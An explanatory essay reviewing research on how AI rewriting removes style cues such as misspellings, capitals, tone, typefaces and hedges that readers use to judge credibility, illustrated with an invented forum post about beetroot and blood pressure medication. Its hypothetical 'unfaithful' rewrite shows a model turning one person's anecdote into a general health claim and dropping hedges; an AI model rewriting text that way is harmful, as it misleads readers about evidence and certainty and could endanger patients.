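# How AI Rewriting Removes the Style Cues Readers Use to Judge Sources

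## What are style cues, and how can rewriting remove them?

A style cue is a feature of how a text looks or sounds, rather than what it claims, that readers use to judge how reliable it is. Examples include spelling, capital letters, tone and a confident manner. Pfänder and Altay noted in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) that people who judge a news item quickly rely on features such as its fonts, picture quality and tone. AI models now paraphrase, summarise and merge texts for readers, often in smooth and neutral prose, so readers see a claim without its original style cues. How much this matters depends partly on cue validity, which is how well a cue separates reliable from unreliable texts in a given setting.

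### One post and two rewrites

Suppose somebody writes this on a health forum:

> MY DOCTOR WONT TELL YOU THIS!! i stoped my bp meds after 2 weeks of beetroot, never felt better

A model asked to restate the post might write a fairly faithful version, such as "One person reports stopping blood pressure medication after two weeks of beetroot and feeling well." It might also write an unfaithful one, such as "Beetroot can lower blood pressure enough that some people no longer need medication."

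Both versions drop the capitals, the exclamation marks, the misspelling and the slangy "bp meds". Both also change the register, the kind of language a text uses, from that of a forum post to something like a health leaflet. But a reader of the faithful version can still see that the evidence is one person's story. The unfaithful version turns that story into a general claim. It also replaces "stopped" with "no longer need", although people can stop taking tablets they still need, and adds a fall in blood pressure that the poster never mentioned.

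The unfaithful version has lost content as well as style, while the faithful version has lost only style. Content here includes provenance, meaning who made a claim, where, and through which intermediaries it passed. It also includes what readers learn from epistemic markers, words such as "may" or "according to" that show how sure a writer is or what a claim rests on. A rewrite can change that expressed certainty even when it is meant to preserve meaning, a problem that *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines.

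The line about the doctor is hard to classify as either content or style. It claims that a doctor is keeping something back, but it is also a stock phrase of miracle-cure advertising, which a wary reader may treat as a warning sign. Both rewrites leave it out, so even the faithful one omits a claim.

Researchers can measure the loss of style and the loss of content separately. *ECHO* (2026) tested an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers by their style and content, before and after an AI model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English. The information in the content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits (one bit is enough to halve a field of equally likely candidates), while the information in the style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits. Rewriting can therefore remove much of a text's style and leave nearly all of its content. The result bears only indirectly on how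 readers judge sources, because these clues help identify who wrote a text rather than whether it is true.

Rewriting has a similar effect on personal stories. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three commercial models rewrite 300 first-person accounts, some of them from Reddit. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, while a computed score of similarity in meaning between original and rewrite averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But a score for a whole text can miss small, important changes. Changing "one person reports" to "some people" in the middle of a long story would probably barely move the score, yet that is the harmful change in the beetroot case. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that even models told to make only grammar edits to human essays significantly altered their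 meaning.

### Kinds of rewriting

What a rewrite removes depends partly on the instructions. A plain paraphrase only has to restate the content in other words, while a style-directed rewrite must keep the content and also adopt a stated manner, such as a calm and serious one. Studies with different aims make roughly this distinction. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) treats paraphrasing and rewriting as separate ways of producing misinformation. *I Am No One* (2026), which is about hiding an author's identity, compares a generic paraphrase, whose instructions don't mention style, with a rewrite into a neutral style and one based on a profile of the author's habits.

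Many everyday requests fall somewhere between the two. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) simulates five ways researchers routinely use language models on their own sentences, including correcting grammar and improving fluency. A request to correct the grammar of the beetroot post doesn't specify a tone, but any competent response will remove the misspelling "stoped".

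In van Nuenen's experiment, models told only to rewrite a story made its style more polished and less personal, as they did when told to improve it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made this shift smaller but did not reverse it. A plain paraphrase can therefore remove many of a text's style cues even when nobody asked for a change of style.

Unlike both, a summary has to leave content out, and the danger is that it will leave out the wrong content. "One person reports" is the most informative phrase in the faithful beetroot rewrite, but it looks like padding to anyone searching for the main point.

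In an AI answer, a model draws on several retrieved sources and writes them up in one voice. One sentence might come from the beetroot post and the next from a hospital's advice page. The two sources look nothing alike on the open web, but in the answer they share a typeface, a tone and a standard of spelling. Readers can tell which sentence came from which source only if the answer explicitly attributes them.

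### How a feature comes to affect credibility

Most of the research treats credibility as a reader's judgement rather than a property of the text. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 181 articles published between 1951 and 2018 and found that most studies distinguish, at least in principle, between the credibility of a source, a message and a medium. Source credibility traditionally combines expertise with trustworthiness. Message credibility is whether the content seems accurate, reliable and objective. Media credibility goes back to surveys that asked Americans which medium they would believe if they received conflicting reports. For the beetroot post, the source is a stranger, the message is the story about the tablets, and the medium is a health forum.

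A style cue can belong to more than one of these categories. A misspelling is a feature of the message, but a reader may use it to judge the person who typed it. Hanimann and colleagues point out that the categories also blur online, where people may take the source to be the writer, the publication or the operator of the website. When an AI model relays the text, readers may also take the model to be the source. Someone who reads the beetroot claim in a chat window may be rating the poster, the claim or the assistant, and researchers who ask only "how credible is this?" cannot tell which. The rating scales help little, because Hanimann and colleagues found that they do not follow the three-way distinction that the studies themselves draw.

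For the step from feature to judgement, the simplest account dates from 2003. BJ Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, drew on four years of Stanford research with more than 6,500 participants, including a large survey of how people judge websites. Two things have to happen before an element of a page affects its credibility: the user notices the element, and the user interprets it as good or bad. Fogg wrote this as a multiplication:

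prominence × interpretation = credibility impact

Prominence is the likelihood that the user notices the element. Suppose a reader has a 0.8 chance of noticing the capitals in the beetroot post, and would take two points off a ten-point rating if they did. The expected effect is −1.6 points. A rewrite without capitals reduces the chance of noticing them to zero, so the effect is also zero, however harshly the reader would have judged them.

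Fogg used the distinction to reconcile two findings about privacy policies. In a telephone survey, people rated a site's privacy policy as a key element of its credibility. In a later study, people who visited actual websites almost never noticed the policy, and it had virtually no effect on their judgements. The telephone survey had measured only interpretation. Likewise, asking people whether bad spelling would put them off doesn't measure its actual effect on them.

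Whether readers notice a feature depends on their involvement, task and experience, among other things, and how they interpret it depends on their assumptions, skill and circumstances. Fogg's example is a Bible verse on a news site, which raises the site's credibility for some visitors and lowers it for others. Capitals and exclamation marks might likewise make a writer seem like a crank to one reader and sincere to another. A rewrite replaces such features with new ones, such as clean spelling and an even tone, which readers can also notice and interpret, probably in the text's favour. Fogg called the theory preliminary and conceded that it may look like organised common sense. It is more useful for keeping track of what readers notice and how they interpret it than for making precise predictions.

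A second theory addresses which readers rely most on surface features. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describe two routes to a change of attitude. People on the central route think through the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source. People want to hold correct attitudes, but their time and knowledge are limited, and they rely more on cues when they are less motivated or less able to think through the arguments. A reader who knows nothing about blood pressure cannot easily assess the beetroot claim and may judge it by how it is written.

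In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 students a recorded case for requiring an exam before graduation. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it might start in ten years, too late to affect them. The arguments were either strong or weak, and were attributed to either a high-school class or a national commission on higher education. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the exam might affect, while the supposed author's expertise mattered more to the rest. The experiment tested only the author's standing as a cue, so extending the result to spelling and tone is an inference.

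Later attempts to repeat the classic findings have been less successful. *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) repeated a 1983 experiment on razor advertisements in Australia, Britain and the United States, and only three of 27 findings were replicated. This is weaker evidence against the original findings than it seems, because the Australian and American participants did not find the "strong" arguments more persuasive than the "weak" ones, and the test cannot work properly without that contrast. Another classic result is that the strength of an argument matters more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes an attempt with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded more, but the difference was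 not reliably larger among people who enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then tested a revised design on 1,219 people at nine sites and found the predicted pattern, but the effect was much smaller than earlier work had suggested.

Fogg describes a 1999 experiment, from an undergraduate honours thesis, in which typing errors on a web page hurt its credibility more when the reader's need for the information was more critical. On a simple reading of the two-route account, we would expect the opposite. Fogg's explanation is that involved readers notice more. Petty and Cacioppo's model can also accommodate the result, because it allows the same feature to act as a cue, as an argument or as a prompt to think more closely, but a theory that flexible rules out rather little. A single student thesis can't settle the question, but it is a reason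 not to assume that only lazy readers use style cues, or that careful readers lose nothing when a model removes them.

### Discernment and general scepticism

If rewriting changes how much people believe, researchers still have to show whether people judge better or worse. Discernment is the ability to rate true items as more credible than false ones. General scepticism is a tendency to doubt true and false items alike. Pfänder and Altay measure discernment by subtracting the average accuracy rating of false news from that of true news. In their illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, people rate true news 0.60 on average and false news 0.36, so discernment is 0.24. The first row of the table repeats those figures, and the other rows are invented.

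| Situation | True items | False items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| A warning makes readers doubt everything | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Readers learn to spot falsehoods | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Rewriting hides useful warning signs | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The warning in the second row lowers belief in false items by as much as the lesson in the third does, so in an experiment that showed people only false items, the warning would look as successful as the lesson. Likewise, if polishing raised both starting figures by 0.10, readers would believe more falsehoods and more truths, but their discernment would still be 0.24.

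Readers are already fairly good at telling true news from false news. Across 67 articles and 194,438 participants, Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. Their errors leaned slightly towards doubting true news, so any measure that simply adds doubt risks making them doubt more of it.

Subtracting averages is a rough method, and some researchers prefer signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two classes apart from how readily they give one answer. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, use it to distinguish people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, their overall threshold for calling claims true, and their tendency to accept whatever suits their own views.

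In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that a warning about AI disinformation made people more doubtful of news without making them measurably better at telling real from fake. They showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how generative AI can produce political disinformation, then asked everyone whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made fakes, had really happened. The odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher among people who had seen the video than among those who had seen none, and the added doubt affected genuine items as well as fakes. On the signal detection measure, where zero means no ability to tell true from false, the group without a video scored 0.12 and the warned group 0.14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The added doubt was slight, since a separate measure of bias towards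 answering "fake" did not differ reliably between the groups.

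## How do spelling, typography and layout affect belief?

Removing a style cue can change what readers believe only if the cue affected their beliefs. Experiments show fairly clearly that spelling mistakes and text in all capitals affect belief, but the evidence on typefaces and colours is much weaker. The effect of a page's overall look is harder to assess, because the best-known evidence is people's own explanations of their judgements.

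### What people say about web pages

*How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which 2,684 people each judged the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic. The sites came from a pool of 100 in ten categories, such as health, news and finance. Participants wrote 2,440 comments explaining their judgements, and 46.1% of these mentioned a site's "design look", meaning its layout, typography, font size or colours. By comparison, 14.3% mentioned the accuracy of the information, 9.0% the tone of the writing and 8.8% the identity of the site's operator. Spelling had no category of its own among the 18 most common topics.

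Design came up in 54.6% of comments on finance sites, but in only 41.8% of those on health sites and 39.6% of those on news sites. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts judged the same sites in their own fields. They paid far less attention to surface features and more to the breadth, depth and quality of the information. This fits the idea that people rely on surface features when they cannot assess the content. The comparison is rough, however, because the experts were few and had the more demanding task of ranking ten sites and writing a detailed assessment of each.

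Comments show what people notice and think worth mentioning, but they are poor evidence about causes. Nobody altered the sites, so the attractive ones may also have been better known or better written. A participant might distrust a site for some other reason and then mention the design because it is easy to describe. The comments also don't show how much the design affected anyone's judgement. To measure that, researchers have to change one feature and keep everything else the same.

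### Spelling mistakes and capital letters

*Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 301 people in Britain. The researchers edited nine passages about multiple sclerosis from public websites into answers of 70 to 100 words on an unmoderated health forum. Each passage had four versions: a clean one, one with five misspellings, one with five capitalised words or phrases, and one with both kinds of error. The misspellings, such as "pisitive" and "theere", were easy to notice and to understand, and the researchers checked that each one occurred on real health sites.

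Each participant read one version of each passage and rated its trustworthiness on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers recorded as 0 to 100. The instructions defined a trustworthy statement as one the participant would be prepared to act on, and did not mention spelling or formatting. Witchel and colleagues avoided asking about these directly because people often misjudge what influences them. They cite research in which university students greatly overestimated how much they had learned from excellent lecturers.

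Compared with the clean versions, misspellings lowered trust by 8.86 points, capitals by 6.41 points, and the two together by 14.33 points. These differences are all very unlikely to be due to chance. They are also large relative to the effect of content, since the most and least trusted passages were about 27 points apart. But the changes were unusually dense, as few writers make five spelling mistakes and use all capitals five times in fewer than a hundred words.

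The combined penalty is almost the sum of the separate ones, which would be 15.27 points. The researchers' model of the results comes to this:

change in trust = −8.86 × M − 6.41 × C + 0.94 × M × C

M is 1 if the passage contains misspellings and 0 otherwise, and C is defined the same way for capitals. The last term measures how much the two penalties overlap, and the true overlap could easily be zero (p = 0.58).

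Because the penalties add up, correcting either kind of error restores some trust. If readers had instead sorted writers into the competent and the incompetent, a second kind of error would have lowered trust no further. A spellchecker would recover part of the loss for the beetroot post, and a model that also removed the capitals would recover the rest. Based on the average for one middling passage in the experiment, a post with both kinds of error would score about 33, and a corrected version would score 47.

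The result does not fully rule out an all-or-nothing judgement, although Witchel and colleagues argue that it does. The 95% confidence interval for the overlap runs from −2.34 to 4.24 points, so a moderate overlap is still possible. The average penalties would also add up if some readers dismissed anyone who misspelled a word and others dismissed anyone who shouted in capitals, even though each reader made an all-or-nothing judgement.

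In a follow-up, *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022), 100 people read similar short passages with zero, two or five typing errors. Two errors lowered trust by 5.91 points and five lowered it by 13.55 points, a little under three points per error in both cases.

The size of the effect is less certain. Five misspellings lowered scores by 8.86 points in the first experiment and 13.55 in the second, although both used much the same material. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The penalty must also level off at some point. Witchel and colleagues cite a study in which professional recruiters penalised five spelling errors in a job application about as heavily as a serious lack of relevant experience, but penalised ten errors no more heavily than five. Recruiters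 who were weak spellers themselves were more lenient.

Many readers know that spelling affects them. When the researchers asked a separate group of 30 people to explain their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, while only 20% mentioned what they already knew about the subject. The researchers had chosen multiple sclerosis partly because they expected people who could not check the claims to rely more on how the posts looked. Patients with the disease might react less strongly to spelling errors, and so might readers who could see the site's name or other people's replies.

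Two common explanations for the penalty are that readers take errors as a sign that the writer lacks education or ability, and that they think the writer didn't care enough to check. Capitals seem to fit the second explanation better, since many people find them rude. The experiments don't separate the two, and either inference can be unfair. Witchel and colleagues note that multiple sclerosis may cause people to make more typing errors, so readers would be penalizing some of the people with the most experience of the disease.

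Cox (2017) cites several studies in which poor spelling and grammar harmed the credibility of professional sites, but notes that it is less clear whether people hold amateur posts to the same standard. Errors lowered trust in both of Witchel's experiments, which imitated an amateur forum. Neither experiment included a professional site for comparison, so they don't show whether readers judge amateur posts as strictly.

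The experiments also measured only trust. The researchers put the same kinds of error into every passage, whether or not its claims were sound, so the results cannot show whether spelling helps readers tell good advice from bad. That depends on whether careless writers are wrong more often.

### Mistakes in news stories

Errors also make news stories less credible to readers, but the size of the effect is harder to determine. Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach asked volunteers to read news stories, some full of grammatical errors, and rate their credibility. The volunteers found the stories with more errors less credible, according to *Sweat the Small Stuff*, a 2017 newspaper column by one of Schmierbach's colleagues. A thesis, *Grammar and cognitive processing of news articles*, reports a similar experiment in which grammatical errors were associated with lower credibility, more mental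 effort and poorer memory of the articles.

A reader who stumbles over a mistake may slow down and work harder at the sentence, yet remember less of the story because the mistake was distracting. In that case, the error would weaken the reader's memory of the content as well as lower their opinion of the writer.

Fred Vultee, a journalism researcher and former newspaper editor, tested how readers respond to mistakes that news organisations had published. According to the American Press Institute, he corrected eight poorly edited articles and had 119 students each read four edited and four unedited articles. Editing raised the average score for professionalism from 10.2 to 12.8 and the score for writing from 11.6 to 14.2. Students' ratings of whether such stories were worth paying for rose less, from 7.5 to 8.8 on a scale from 1 to 24.

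The articles were realistic, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of spelling or grammar, because Vultee also made the articles clearer and better organised. The scores also didn't measure whether the students believed the stories, and a reader can think an article is badly written but still accept that the events in it happened. Students who thought the media were to their left or right politically responded more strongly to the editing than students who thought the media shared their views.

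The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported Vultee's view that readers notice bad grammar, garbled sentences and misspelled or misused words, but care little about house style, such as whether a newspaper abbreviates "road" or starts a paragraph with a number. Once the obvious mistakes are fixed, correcting house style may therefore increase readers' trust only slightly.

Readers also miss many errors. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman tested 300 people on news articles, some of which contained mathematical mistakes, and several readers struggled to recall or recognise them. Those who thought they had seen errors rated both the content and its source lower, whether or not the article contained any. This fits Fogg's point that readers have to notice a feature before it can affect credibility. The effect could also run in reverse, if readers who already disliked an article assumed that it contained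 mistakes.

*Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017) examined basic errors in digital news and concluded that their influence on perceived credibility is "not so straightforward". Together, the news studies support the idea that conspicuous errors make a story seem worse, but they do not provide a figure as dependable as those from the health-forum experiments.

### Colour contrast

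Typography could affect belief through processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something. According to one theory, people mistake this ease for familiarity, and they tend to think familiar statements are true. If so, making a sentence easier to see should make it more believable.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to see. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 simple statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more visible ones true more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to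 process is likely to make it seem truer.

A 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke narrowed this claim. Statements in high contrast seemed truer than those in low contrast only when their contrast differed from that of the statements just before them. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue that this is because people respond more to changes in ease than to ease itself. If so, setting a whole page in clear black type should do little to make it more believable, because no part of it is easier to read than the rest.

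The effect of contrast can be small even when researchers mix high-contrast and low-contrast statements in the same test. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, showed people trivia statements, then asked them to rate the truth of new statements and paraphrases of the earlier ones, some in high contrast and others in low contrast. In the first experiment, high contrast raised the average truth rating from 4.26 to 4.36 on a six-point scale, while having seen the content before raised it from 4.09 to 4.52. In the second, high contrast raised the rating by 0.24 points and repetition raised it by 0.82.

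High contrast did make participants rate the statements as more beautiful, by a full point in the first experiment and by 1.28 points in the second. Vogel and colleagues infer that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and mostly use the kind that is relevant to the question. When people judge whether a sentence is true, they give more weight to how easily its meaning comes to mind than to how clearly the letters stand out. The same results show that repeating a claim can make it more believable even when it is paraphrased.

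*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) found that neither the contrast of the text nor a sudden change in contrast affected truth judgements. Its two online studies, one of them preregistered, were based on the 2008 experiment and varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so they did register the difference and found the text easier to read.

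One failed replication doesn't disprove the earlier findings, and differences between people's screens could add noise to an online study. Aktepe and Heck tried to limit this noise in one condition by having participants calibrate the colours first. They also combined their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. Earlier estimates of its size had varied widely, from about 0.1 to more than 1.5 standard deviations. A small effect under some conditions remains possible, but a large and general one now looks unlikely.

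### Typefaces

The best-known test of typefaces was a quiz on the *New York Times* website. In July 2012 the filmmaker Errol Morris asked readers there whether they were optimists or pessimists, and showed them a passage by the physicist David Deutsch about the danger from asteroids. As The Atlantic's *The Healthiest Typeface* recounts, Morris asked whether they agreed that "we live in an era of unprecedented safety", and how confident they were in their answer. Readers didn't know that the passage appeared in one of six typefaces at random: Baskerville, Computer Modern, Georgia, Helvetica, Trebuchet or Comic Sans.

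More than 45,000 people responded. Morris analysed the answers with David Dunning, a psychologist at Cornell University, and found that readers were most likely to accept the claim when it was in Baskerville, a traditional book typeface. The p-value was 0.0068, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. If typefaces made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur less than 1% of the time.

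The effect is small. With about 7,500 readers per typeface, a p-value of this size corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points in agreement. Morris also compared six typefaces. If he singled out Baskerville only after seeing the results, a simple correction would multiply the p-value by six, to about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence.

Kent Anderson pointed out on The Scholarly Kitchen that the typefaces also differed in apparent size and in the spacing between letters and lines. Readers all judged the same passage on their own devices, so Baskerville's small advantage might not extend to other claims or screens. Even if it does, the reason could be that people associate Baskerville with serious books, rather than anything in its design.

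According to The Architect's Newspaper (2015), only one of the 45,000 respondents wrote to Morris to say they had noticed the difference in type. The number who noticed is unknown, because most people who notice an odd typeface on a website don't write to the author about it. The single message therefore doesn't show that the typeface influenced readers without their knowledge.

Hard-to-read type may make readers less impressed without making them more discerning. In four experiments, people rated pseudo-profound statements, which sound deep but mean nothing, as less profound overall when the font was difficult to read. An additional analysis found that the font did not reliably change the gap between these ratings and those for real inspirational quotations. Lower profundity ratings also don't necessarily mean less belief, because a reader can find a sentence shallow without thinking it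 false.

Of these visual cues, only conspicuous misspellings and words in all capitals have solid experimental support, and the best measurements come from one research team and one medical topic. So when a model turns the beetroot post into a tidy paragraph, removing "stoped" and the capitals probably matters much more than changing the typeface. Moving the text from a cluttered forum to a clean chat window could also matter, since people often mention design. To measure that effect, researchers would have to show readers the same words, mistakes included, in both layouts.

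## How do tone, jargon and ease of reading affect belief?

A spellchecker can correct "stoped" in the beetroot post without changing the post's tone. An AI rewrite often changes the wording as well. It may replace an insult with a neutral criticism, a technical term with an everyday one, or a cautious claim with a flat statement. Experiments show that such changes can strongly affect what readers think of a writer, but they often have less effect on whether readers accept the writer's claims. Several studies measured only what readers thought of the writer.

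### Insults and swearing

Insults make experts seem less trustworthy. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, describe another of their experiments, on scientific debates about health. Participants found speakers less trustworthy, and their information less credible, when the speakers criticised "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes" rather than "a series of methodological mistakes".

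But readers can think less of an expert without thinking less of the research. In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues gave 222 prospective teachers a newspaper article in which two scientists argued either neutrally or rudely. Those who read the rude version rated the scientists lower for expertise, integrity and benevolence, but both groups gave similar ratings of how useful the findings might be in the classroom.

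*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) found a similar split in four preregistered experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media discussion in which one person spread misinformation about a vaccine or genetically modified food. In most versions, a second person rebutted it. The hostile messages made the same arguments as the neutral ones but added swear words, insults and words in capitals. Before and after reading, participants reported their attitudes and whether they would get the vaccine or buy the food.

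Hostility lowered the perceived competence of the misinformation by 0.95 standard deviations, a large effect, but made it only slightly less persuasive. The neutral version reduced people's intentions to get the vaccine or buy the food by only 0.12 standard deviations more than the hostile one. For attitudes, the difference was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, these differences are about two points and one point. Both differences were reliably below 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest effect that Schmid and Werner had decided would matter. By comparison, reading neutral misinformation with no rebuttal lowered attitudes and intentions by 0.35 to 0.56 standard deviations.

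The hostile tone made the writer seem much less competent but had little effect on the misinformation's influence. In the researchers' statistical models, the lower competence ratings reduced that influence by three to five points out of 100, more than the total effect of tone, so something else may have worked in the opposite direction. Schmid and Werner suggest that a hostile writer can also seem more authentic, hold readers' attention better, or convey how outrageous the other side's position is. A simpler possibility is that the models overestimate the role of competence, because people may rate a message as more competent when they already agree with it.

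The spelling experiments by Witchel and colleagues measured only trust. If readers responded to their forum posts as they did to Schmid and Werner's discussions, misspellings and capitals would lower belief much less than they lowered trust.

The tone of misinformation may matter more when nobody rebuts it. In the third experiment, neutral misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more than hostile misinformation did, but only when there was no rebuttal. The fourth experiment, on food, did not repeat this pattern. Schmid and Werner found no evidence that tone had less influence on people who cared about the issue or enjoyed thinking, although that would be expected under Petty and Cacioppo's two-route model.

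### Enthusiasm

Positive language can also damage credibility. König and Jucks showed 270 German students a health-forum post explaining how researchers had combined brain scans with AI. In one version the author kept to the facts. In the other he also called the method "simple and ingenious", a result "groundbreaking" and many of the applications "breathtaking". The enthusiasm lowered the credibility of the information from 5.11 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale (about 0.55 standard deviations), although König and Jucks had predicted an increase. It also made the author seem less expert and considerably more manipulative.

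The author introduced himself as either a university scientist or a lobbyist for the makers of imaging equipment. Participants rated the information almost equally credible in both cases, with averages of 4.83 for the scientist and 4.75 for the lobbyist, although 86% remembered his employer correctly. So a style cue had more effect than an explicit statement of who the author worked for. The comparison favours style, though, because the enthusiasm ran through the whole post and the employer appeared in a single sentence. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports similar results from another forum experiment, in which positive wording lowered trust in the author and the credibility of the claims, while the author's profession had no reliable effect on either.

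Enthusiastic language lowered the scientist's integrity rating from 4.79 to 4.28 but left the lobbyist's at about 4.55. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective and lobbyists to promote something. If so, rewriting enthusiastic text in neutral prose would help a scientist's reputation more than a lobbyist's.

The participants were all students, and König and Jucks warn that Germans may value neutral language more than Americans do. The post also answered a neutrally worded question, which may have made an excited tone seem out of place. The penalty might be smaller on a chatty forum where exclamation marks are common.

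### News that AI has rewritten

The clearest test of tone in AI-rewritten text found no reliable effect on trust. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) took a news article about emergency managers preparing for less help from the US federal government. They had AI models rewrite it in four versions, using either neutral or highly emotional language and either balanced or one-sided arguments. Three reviewers with expertise in political science checked that the rewrites had the intended tone. Each rewrite then went to 45 Americans, and another 45 read the original.

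Average trust in the rewritten articles ranged from 5.20 to 5.44 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.38 for the original, and none of these differences was reliable. The emotional versions did raise disgust, from 2.62 on a five-point scale for the original to 3.36. They also averaged slightly higher trust (5.44 and 5.42) than the neutral versions (5.27 and 5.20), although the paper's abstract reports that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness.

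The abstract also differs from the results on disclosure. After the first ratings, the researchers told participants that a language model had modified the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point (0.21 standard deviations), but the abstract describes a modest improvement. The disclosure may not have caused the whole drop, because participants had also just seen the original and were answering the same questions a second time.

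The experiment does not establish that tone is irrelevant to trust in news. It used only one article, and some participants may not have read it carefully. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers for problems such as being incoherent, clearly AI-generated or about something else, such as hotels. Readers of the original rated it 5.00 out of 7 for bias and 5.38 for trustworthiness, an odd combination that could mean some of them chose high numbers for everything. Careless answers would hide real differences between the versions. If participants had answered carefully, 90 readers for each tone would probably have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one König and Jucks found for enthusiasm.

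Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants whether they would rely on an AI summary whose tone made distressing news less upsetting without changing the facts. About 29% were comfortable with this unconditionally, and another 34% only if the summary was clearly labeled.

### Hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "presumably", that makes a claim more cautious. Hedging could raise or lower trust. Janssen and Jucks, in *The Impact of Communicating Advocacy and Scientific Uncertainty on a Scientist's Trustworthiness*, describe two conflicting expectations of scientists who discuss political issues. People want them to give direct, concrete advice, but also to weigh the pros and cons and admit what they don't know. Hedging helps a scientist meet the second expectation but makes it harder to meet the first.

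In the available studies, readers responded better to caution. König and Jucks report that in an experiment by Mayweg-Paus and Jucks, people accepted information from an online health article more, and thought about it more deeply, when it said that something "is presumably similar" rather than "is similar". In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?* (2017), Mayweg-Paus and Jucks had 150 university students read a discussion between two experts about children's use of computers. The students found the experts more trustworthy when each gave arguments on both sides than when one argued only for and the other only against. This doesn't quite test hedging, because an expert can present both sides and still sound certain about every point.

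Greater acceptance of a hedged claim doesn't prove that hedging makes a writer more persuasive. "Beetroot may lower blood pressure" is easier to accept than "beetroot lowers blood pressure" because it claims less. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers accept the first sentence and 60 accept the second. If an AI model deletes "may", ten fewer readers accept the sentence, but the 60 who do now believe a stronger claim than the source made. An experiment that measures only acceptance would record a drop in belief, even though the deletion may have misled more people. To detect this, researchers would have to ask readers how certain they are that beetroot lowers blood pressure, rather than whether they agree with the sentence.

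### Jargon and simpler wording

Everyday words can make health advice seem more credible. König and Jucks cite an experiment by Thon and Jucks in which forum authors seemed more trustworthy, and their information more credible, when they wrote "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction".

Processing fluency is one possible explanation. It covers how easily readers process words and grammar, as well as how legible the type is. In *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017) reviewed 40 articles and concluded that all kinds of fluency lead people to judge things more favourably. But they searched only for work published by the end of 2015, before Aktepe and Heck's failed replication on colour contrast, and only five of the 30 experimental studies they included concerned health care.

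In one of those studies, Rennekamp adapted a company's financial report into a more readable version and a less readable one. People were more likely to trust the readable version, but they also reacted more strongly to what it said, valuing the company more highly after good news and less highly after bad news. If the same applies to health claims, simpler prose could help some false claims but hurt others by making their weak arguments easier to spot.

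Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues describe an "easiness effect", in which people who read simplified science agree with it more and feel less need to consult an expert. They may feel that they understand enough to decide for themselves. Someone who reads the unfaithful beetroot rewrite, for instance, may understand every sentence without realising that deciding whether to stop the tablets requires knowledge the text doesn't provide.

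In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) tested whether AI simplification makes scientists seem more trustworthy. GPT-4 wrote short summaries from the abstracts of papers in *PNAS*, a general science journal, following the journal's guidance for its non-specialist summaries. In one experiment, 274 people each read three summaries, some by GPT-4 and some by the papers' authors, and rated the credibility and trustworthiness of the scientist behind each one on seven-point scales. Average credibility was 4.72 for the GPT-4 summaries and 4.47 for the authors' summaries, and average trustworthiness was 4.70 and 4.42.

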